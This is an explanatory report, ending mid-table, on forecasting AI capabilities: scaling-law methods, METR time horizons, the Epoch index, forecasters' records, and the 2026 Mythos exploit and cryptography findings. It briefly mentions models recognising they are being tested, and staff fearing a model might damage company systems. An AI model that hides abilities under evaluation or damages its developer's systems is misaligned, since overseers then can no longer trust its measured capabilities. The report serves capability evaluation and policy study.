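The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the S-shaped curve. A is its upper limit, B is its lower limit, and F is a floor that keeps the score flat until the rise begins. The ratio of β₁ to β₂ is the increase in help, H, that has the same effect as ten times the compute. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, for example, that increase would be 0.5. The scores of small models given hints lie on the rising part of the curve and determine the constants. Setting H to zero then gives the forecast for a large model on the original test.

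For the main result, the researchers used logit mixing and fitted only models with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs. Their forecast for a model with 10²³ FLOPs (1,000 times that limit) was within 3 percentage points of its true score of 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same smaller models' scores without hints gave a forecast that was 13 points too low, and including models with a tenth of the larger model's compute reduced the error only to 12 points.

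The researchers also averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking, and tested this approach on Delphi and four families of post-trained models. The tests included competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The median error was 21 points with the standard curve and 4.3 with hints. The hinted forecast was more accurate in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the standard curve predicted a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

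Part of that advantage comes from the weakness of the standard method. When all the small models score near zero, almost any curve fits their scores, so the standard forecast can be far too high or far too low. The target models also already existed, so these were tests on withheld results, unlike OpenAI's registered predictions. Still, the hinted forecasts used the same models and had to draw on information that the plain scores did not contain.

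The accuracy of the predictions depended on repeated training runs. The researchers trained most of the Delphi models three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. With logit mixing, the average error over nine sets of fitted models was 3.3 points, but it rose to 10.2 when they used only the original run at each size. The increase reflects the variation between runs that Zhao and colleagues found in small networks, and a developer who trains each small model only once cannot average it out.

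Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also use worked solutions, but the model reads an expert's solution instead of writing its own. At each token, they record how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. They combined 80 such measures to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult tests they had not used for fitting. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. Such measures also roughly halved the error in forecasting across an 18-fold increase in compute within a training run.

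### What the forecasts need

All these methods predict scores on particular tests, so they need a named task and a way to mark the answers. Methods that use hints also need a correct worked solution to every problem, and those that use fine-tuning need examples of the task, often a few hundred. For Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues had a frontier model write the solutions and kept only the questions it answered correctly. This approach is suitable for predicting when a small developer's model will catch up with the frontier, but not for predicting an ability that frontier models lack, because no existing model could write the solutions.

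The training recipe must also stay the same, or change only in ways the method can measure. For example, the ceiling that Zhang and colleagues estimated for mathematics kept rising as post-training improved. Forecasts from a ladder of smaller models trained before such a change will be too low, however well the curve fits.

### Dangerous abilities

Abilities that could cause serious harm often fail these requirements. Finding flaws in known software comes closest to meeting them, because people can name the task, check whether an attack works and write out past solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not run any safety tests, but they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it. They cite another team that used this approach to rank models that almost never succeed at agentic programming tasks. Cost would be an obstacle. They estimate that one attempt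 by a frontier model at a realistic cyberattack exercise from the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000. At that price, ten attempts at each of eleven hint levels with five models would cost at least $1.65 million, although small models are cheaper to run.

For an ability such as designing a new pathogen, a safe test can measure only parts of the task, such as knowledge of laboratory methods. Writing full solutions would create the instructions that the developer wants to keep from spreading, and fine-tuning a small model on them would make that model more dangerous. Developers also cannot write tests or solutions for an attack that no one has thought of. Deception is even harder to test for, because a test has to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

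Indirect forecasts may do better here. Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on general ability and programming skill, which developers can measure safely. If general ability is about to rise sharply, it makes sense to schedule more misuse tests, even though no one can say which dangerous ability will appear. Only the developer has the small models trained with its current recipe, so outsiders have less evidence and must rely on public models or on trends over calendar time.

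How precise a forecast needs to be also depends on how people will use the ability. An error of 3 percentage points matters little for a school mathematics test. But suppose a developer predicts that a model will never succeed at a certain attack, and the true rate is 3%. Someone who can try 100 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

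## The record of trend lines and expert forecasts

Outsiders forecast AI capabilities by plotting the best results so far against the date and extending the line. This gives a rough estimate of what the best system will be able to do by a given month, whoever builds it. A single benchmark is a poor basis for such a line because models soon approach the top score. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are two measures designed to stay useful for longer.

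### METR's time horizon

METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's time horizon, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

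For each agent, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, which can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

In August 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take 25 minutes. A logistic curve through these two estimates, with task length on a log scale, implies that GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours.

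"Half the time" is an average over different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026. Estimates on the revised set have wide error ranges, especially for the newest models:

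| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

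The ranges are wide because long tasks are scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

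The horizon has been growing faster in recent years. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. For models released since 2023, METR's January estimate was a doubling every 131 days, with a range of 107 to 161. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update, which is tenfold growth a year. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending, but the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

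Some of the bend comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older task set and 131 days on the revised one. The revised set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through that easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so progress in those two years may look faster than it was. This can't explain why growth stayed fast afterwards.

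The trend's slope is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty in the human working times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never moved the doubling time by more than 10%. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, and the slope would stay the same.

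There is only weak evidence of sudden jumps above the trend line, as opposed to changes in its slope. The best candidate for a jump is Claude Opus 4.6. Understanding AI points out that its horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon should have risen from about 6 hours to about 8 in that time. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but 8 is well inside its error range.

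### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI puts many benchmarks, 41 in mid-2026, on one scale. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch uses those that have taken several to work out how hard the tests are relative to each other. If the same models score 80% on one test and 20% on another, the second is harder, and a model that took only the second can still be placed on the scale. The method assumes an S-shaped curve for each benchmark:

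expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise. A model's index value is the *C* that best fits its known scores.

In January 2026 the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Tech Jack Solutions, summarising Epoch's update of May 2026, reports growth of about 8 points a year before 2024 and about 15.5 since, so this trend has also steepened. At the faster rate, the top score would reach about 170 at the start of 2027. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* expected a higher score, with about a 73% chance that it would exceed 170.

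A steady rise in the index is harder to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. A rise from 140 to 150 need not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. If Lewis is right, the index can rank models, but claims that progress is "steady" or "twice as fast" are true only of the chosen scale.

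### Two developers' internal indexes

Anthropic and Google each keep an index, and in autumn 2026 the two supported different conclusions. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report, describes an index that had risen steadily. The new model scored above the trend, which the report attributes to more compute and organisational investment. It reports no significant speed-up from AI doing research.

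A month later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress there had sped up. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities more broadly were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

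Both accounts may be correct, since the companies have different models and use different tests. But a single model above a straight trend line could be a one-off or the start of an upward bend. Results from Google's next few models will show which it was, and a government that has to decide sooner should allow for both possibilities.

### How the forecasters did

People who forecast AI progress have more often been too cautious than too bold. In a 2021 contest, Steinhardt commissioned forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks, and he reviewed the results in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model in 2021 scored about 7%. The central forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 52% surprisingly high. In June 2022, Google's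 Minerva scored 50.3%, close to the forecast for three years later.

Forecasters predicted a score of 57% on MMLU for June 2022, and the actual score was 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, and both outcomes fell well within his range.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report, says that 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, took part. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. According to the institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the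 experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models actually reached on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts), and the superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%.

The largest error was in predicting when an AI would achieve gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The experts' central estimate was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems did it in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

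Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI scored a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted where things would stand at the end of that year:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
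| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high". The median answer was a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Some also thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on dangerous skills, which may partly explain the low forecast for Cybench, since respondents were predicting published scores.

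Some well-known predictions were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had models reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2025. The actual figure was about 75%, as the forum user tdko pointed out. That same month, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that there had been good arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's time horizon on METR's tasks at the time was a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that greatly scaling up reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump.

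The next forecast was too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied less than 20 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November the horizon was about a working week, near the top of her range, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

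Errors in forecasts of benchmark scores seem to have shrunk. The forecast for MATH was 38 points too low after one year, while the worst benchmark forecast for 2025 was 20 points too low. But different people made these forecasts. The AI Digest recruited its 2025 respondents through its newsletter and social media. Most had worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they may have been more accurate only because they expected fast progress and 2025 was a fast year. Surveying the same people repeatedly is a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute has since assembled a panel of 339 experts and surveys them about once a month, which allows researchers to track their errors over time.

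### Why the total is smooth and the parts are not

Epoch's formula shows how scores on a single benchmark can jump while the index rises steadily. Suppose the best model's index value rises from 140 to 150, which takes about eight months at the recent rate, and two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145. If a is 0.3 for the first benchmark, the expected score rises from 18% to 82%. If a is 0.05 for the second, the expected score rises from 44% to 56%. Someone who follows only the index would not see this difference. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is a real example of such a jump.

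Models are also better at some kinds of task than others, and a single index value averages out these differences. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that Claude models do better at software engineering than their general index value implies, and worse at mathematics.

Hindsight makes the trend lines look more predictable than they were. METR's trend starts in 2019, but METR published it only in March 2025, so nobody in 2021 could have extended it. When METR changes its tasks, it also re-estimates older models, which changes the earlier part of the trend. Analysts can add a benchmark to an index only after somebody has built it, and people usually build benchmarks where they already expect models to make progress. Neither line reflects abilities that nobody thought to test.

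Forecasters who extend a trend plotted against the date also assume that whatever drives it will keep growing as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If the two contribute equally and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms already contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. A forecaster who extends the faster trend therefore assumes that research will keep up this pace, even if good ideas get harder to find. A cut in spending would slow the trend.

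### Using a trend line to plan

A trend line is most useful for judging when systems will reach a general level of ability. Errors in the measured time horizon have a fairly small effect on these forecasts. If the true horizon is half the published one, the forecast date is later by one doubling time, which is now less than four months. The growth rate matters more over longer periods. Starting from a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, in November 2026, a doubling time of seven months gives about 130 hours a year later, and one of 3.6 months gives about 400. A plan that works only at one end of that range depends on predicting the growth rate correctly.

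The trend line is a poor guide to how well a system will do in a particular workplace. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks the result, and METR warns that agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from the trend with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. For an 80% chance of success, the projected task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI's models and 41 times too long for Google's. Some of that gap is expected because real projects include tasks that may be impossible for anyone. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. This is more troubling because it suggests that even the slope of the trend may not carry over from tests to work.

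AI progress may lag further behind on work that depends on judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

Neither trend line predicts when a particular dangerous ability will appear. The closest substitute is to ask forecasters directly, and in the 2025 survey their median answers were too low on both hacking competitions and help with biological and chemical weapons. Two questions are a small sample, but a government that had waited for the median date before preparing a safeguard would have been late both times.

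## Two cases from 2026: software attacks and codebreaking

Hacking was among the skills that forecasters underestimated in the 2025 survey. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its strongest model off the market, largely because the model was so good at attacking software. In December, US officials told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to replace their encryption sooner than planned, because AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Outsiders have tested the hacking ability in detail but know very little about the codebreaking.

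### What Anthropic reported about Claude Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model in early 2026, could find vulnerabilities but almost never managed to write an exploit by itself. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

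"We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Carlini and colleagues write. They call the capabilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which also made the model better at repairing software. Nobody designed the ability, but Anthropic was looking for it and regularly ran its models against about a thousand open-source projects to see how serious a failure they could cause. The word "explicitly" also allows for training that taught the skill indirectly. A model that learns to write and debug code learns much of what an attacker needs, and only Anthropic knows how much of the training material dealt with security.

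Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits and briefed US officials. It expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 18 months, so restricting access could give defenders only a head start.

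Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds for certain dangers, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the decision to restrict access "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Staff made it after seeing what the model could do. OpenAI did refer to a threshold when it made a similar decision in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that area.

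### How large the jump was

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. It estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

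The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access.

A month after the launch, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported results on two new benchmarks built mainly by university researchers. ExploitGym asks for working exploits for 898 known flaws, and ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in a browser component. The size of the improvement depends heavily on how each test gives credit:

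| Test | Partial credit? | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | No | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym: working exploits for 898 flaws | No | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: full control, out of 41 flaws | No | 0 | 21 |
| AISI network: full takeovers in ten attempts | No | 0 | 3 |
| AISI network: average steps completed, out of 32 | Yes | 16 | 22 |

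Compounding errors can produce gaps as large as the one on ExploitGym. If writing an exploit took ten independent steps, Opus 4.6's success rate of 1.7% would mean it got 66% of steps right, and Mythos Preview's rate of 17.5% would mean 84%. A moderate improvement on each step would then look like a new skill in the overall success rate.

Anthropic's tests on open-source projects fit this pattern. Anthropic grades the worst crash a model can cause in each place on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595, just over twice as many. At the most serious level, where the attacker takes control of the program, Opus 4.6 caused none and Mythos Preview caused ten.

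AISI's count of full takeovers is weak evidence by itself. If both models were equally likely to succeed, all three successes in the twenty attempts would still come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The Firefox and ExploitGym samples are large enough to rule out luck.

Compounding probably isn't the whole explanation. ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 abilities and tests each separately. Every tested model could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards got any further. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the browser's next layer of protection, which it did in over half of the cases. This looks like a single step that earlier models nearly always failed. But each of the 16 abilities may consist of many smaller steps, so the results can't distinguish one hard step from several moderately hard ones.

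All the models in the ExploitBench comparison used the same harness, so it can't explain the gap. One other model gained full control in 2 of the 41 cases, but only with a proprietary harness. AISI found that performance was still rising at its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Carlini and colleagues spent almost $20,000 on a thousand runs that searched OpenBSD, the operating system with the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

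### Epoch AI's check

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares Mythos Preview with the trend among models released since early 2025. It uses a special version of Epoch's capabilities index that combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range of 3 to 13 months), reaching in April a level that the trend implied for about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range of 1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview was therefore a jump on a scale that combines many tests, but the size of that jump is uncertain.

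Some early comparisons found little difference between the two models. Epoch AI attributes this partly to benchmarks on which both scored near the maximum, and partly to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one partners received in April. AISI initially reported that the model could not complete a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, but Epoch AI notes that AISI has since recorded three completions in ten attempts with the April version. A claim about what "Mythos" can do is hard to assess unless it specifies the version.

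The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because spending rose at the same time. In April 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. But Project Glasswing had just brought a lot of money into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding one without being pointed to the right code.

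The curl project provides a better comparison. Its widely used code for transferring data is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This is only one project, and its code may have had few flaws left to find.

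Epoch AI concludes that the model clearly advanced exploit writing, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. Anthropic's own review supports the point about judgement: security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89%. Fewer false alarms and better judgement are still useful in practice, because people have to check every report before anyone fixes the flaw.

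### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast of how well Mythos Preview would write exploits, so strictly speaking no forecast failed. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That was true of Opus 4.6, but an early version of Mythos Preview had been available inside the company since 24 February. Outsiders who took the statement as a guide to the coming months were relying on evidence from a model that Anthropic had already surpassed.

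Early signs during training suggested to Anthropic that the model would have very strong general abilities. Staff worried that it might damage the company's systems, so for the first time they held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before making it widely available internally. They had this evidence of general ability before they had measured what the model could do to other people's software. This is consistent with the forecasting research, in which general ability is easier to predict than any particular skill.

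Outsiders could have made a rough forecast. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a notable jump in cyber capabilities with Opus 4.6 in February and cites a UK government estimate that these capabilities were doubling every four months, twice as fast as before. Opus 4.6 had also succeeded twice on Firefox, so the success rate was no longer zero. If Anthropic had comparable success rates for several earlier models, it could have tried to extend the trend, as Hu and colleagues did for programming problems.

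But Epoch AI only drew the line that puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead in June, partly from benchmarks that appeared after the model's launch. A forecaster in March had mostly older tests, which the best models were close to completing. That forecaster could reasonably have expected models to write good exploits before long, but had no good basis for naming April. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have made a better forecast, because they don't have the results from its smaller models.

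### The cryptography findings

Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. Nobody has proved that this is hard, but people trust it because decades of attempts have failed. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve such problems, so NIST, the US standards agency, has adopted "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. Many organisations planned to switch to them over several years.

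On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The researchers found them "in recent months, while testing unreleased models", and the companies promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies state that the post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. They have not disclosed the names of the algorithms, their methods, or the exact dates of discovery. Both had planned to switch their own systems to the post-quantum standards several years from now, but have moved the switch to the first half of 2027.

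The private discussions had started much earlier, in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their progress on the relevant mathematics was much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. One of the agencies they told was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own.

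The public learned of this on 2 December from two official messages that seemed to conflict. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Its notice, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), describes the discoveries together with quantum computing as "a significant threat". British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and also saw no immediate threat.

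*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts had no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly. The two official messages are compatible because, as the NSA notice warns, adversaries are already recording encrypted data to read later. If a document must stay secret for ten years and someone breaks its encryption in five, the owner needed better encryption when sending it. *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning* (Eddy, 2026) reports that nine large technology companies also called for a faster switch.

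### Whether the codebreaking was sudden or predictable

No public graph shows how earlier models did on the same problems, so nobody outside the companies and the government can say whether the ability improved suddenly. A discovery would look sudden even if the skill behind it had grown slowly for years, because an attack on a cipher either works or doesn't.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other targeted a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic published these results almost four months after launching the model.

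In September, three months before the joint statement, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption, such as RSA. The warning may have come after the discoveries, however, because the companies are keeping the dates secret and their talks with officials had begun in the summer. VandeHei's report that progress was faster than expected suggests that people inside the companies had expected slower progress. They have not published their expectations, so nobody can check how far off they were.

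The methods that forecast a larger model's test scores would have helped little here, because nobody can write a test for an unknown weakness. There may also be no weakness to find, and even a very capable model can't find a flaw in sound mathematics. A forecaster would have had to be right about both the models and the cryptography to predict the December findings. Given general progress in mathematics, forecasters had reason to expect that some widely used cryptographic method might fail, but they couldn't say which one or when.

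The most likely explanation is the one Anthropic proposed for hacking, that general improvement carries over to a field nobody singled out in training. Making many attempts may also have helped, because success in codebreaking can often be recognised reliably. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a full attack such as the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check, because even when a computer can verify the proof, experts still have to make sure that the theorem states the right thing.

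Both explanations are guesses as long as the methods stay secret. The joint statement credits "researchers" who were testing models, so the public can't tell how much the models contributed and how much the experts did. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests general progress at the frontier more than one lucky training run. But they may have found different weaknesses, or may have started looking at about the same time. Both companies deliberately test what their models can do in cryptography before release, so users did not discover this ability by accident.

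### The reported request to pause

According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause their work on breaking encryption, and it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times account in which the NSA made the request weeks before the public warning and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes how the NSA pushed back on these reports on 8 December and denied that it was slowing AI, so exactly what the agency asked for is in dispute.

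Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports coordinating with security agencies and disclosing discoveries carefully, especially when people need time to repair their systems. But she argues against slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If legitimate researchers slow down, adversaries can still find the same weaknesses, and defenders will learn of them later.

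Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies, which cite her article in their statement, have an interest in continuing their research. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but it works better against a long halt than against a pause of a few weeks while officials prepare a warning. It also leaves out the risk of theft. A laboratory that finds an attack gives defenders time to prepare, but the attack could then be stolen, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work.

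Which of these effects is larger depends mainly on how soon someone else would have found the same weaknesses. If a rival was a few months behind, a pause would have delayed defenders and protected very little, but theft was the greater danger if the nearest rival was years behind. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests the gap was short, but both have far more computing power than most possible attackers. Officials who know the methods and dates can estimate the gap better than the public can.

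## How policy papers explain the matter to non-specialists

An official who has to respond to a discovery like those of 2026 will probably rely on a summary rather than read the research on scaling laws and scoring rules. Four such summaries use "emergence" in different senses and give readers different expectations. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote the earliest, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, for policymakers and funders as well as engineers. CSET published its explainer on emergent abilities in 2024. The Center for AI Policy, a US group that campaigned for AI regulation, issued its one-page *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* the same year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international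 organisations.

| Account | Meaning of "emergence" | Main analogy or example | The mirage argument | What the reader should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
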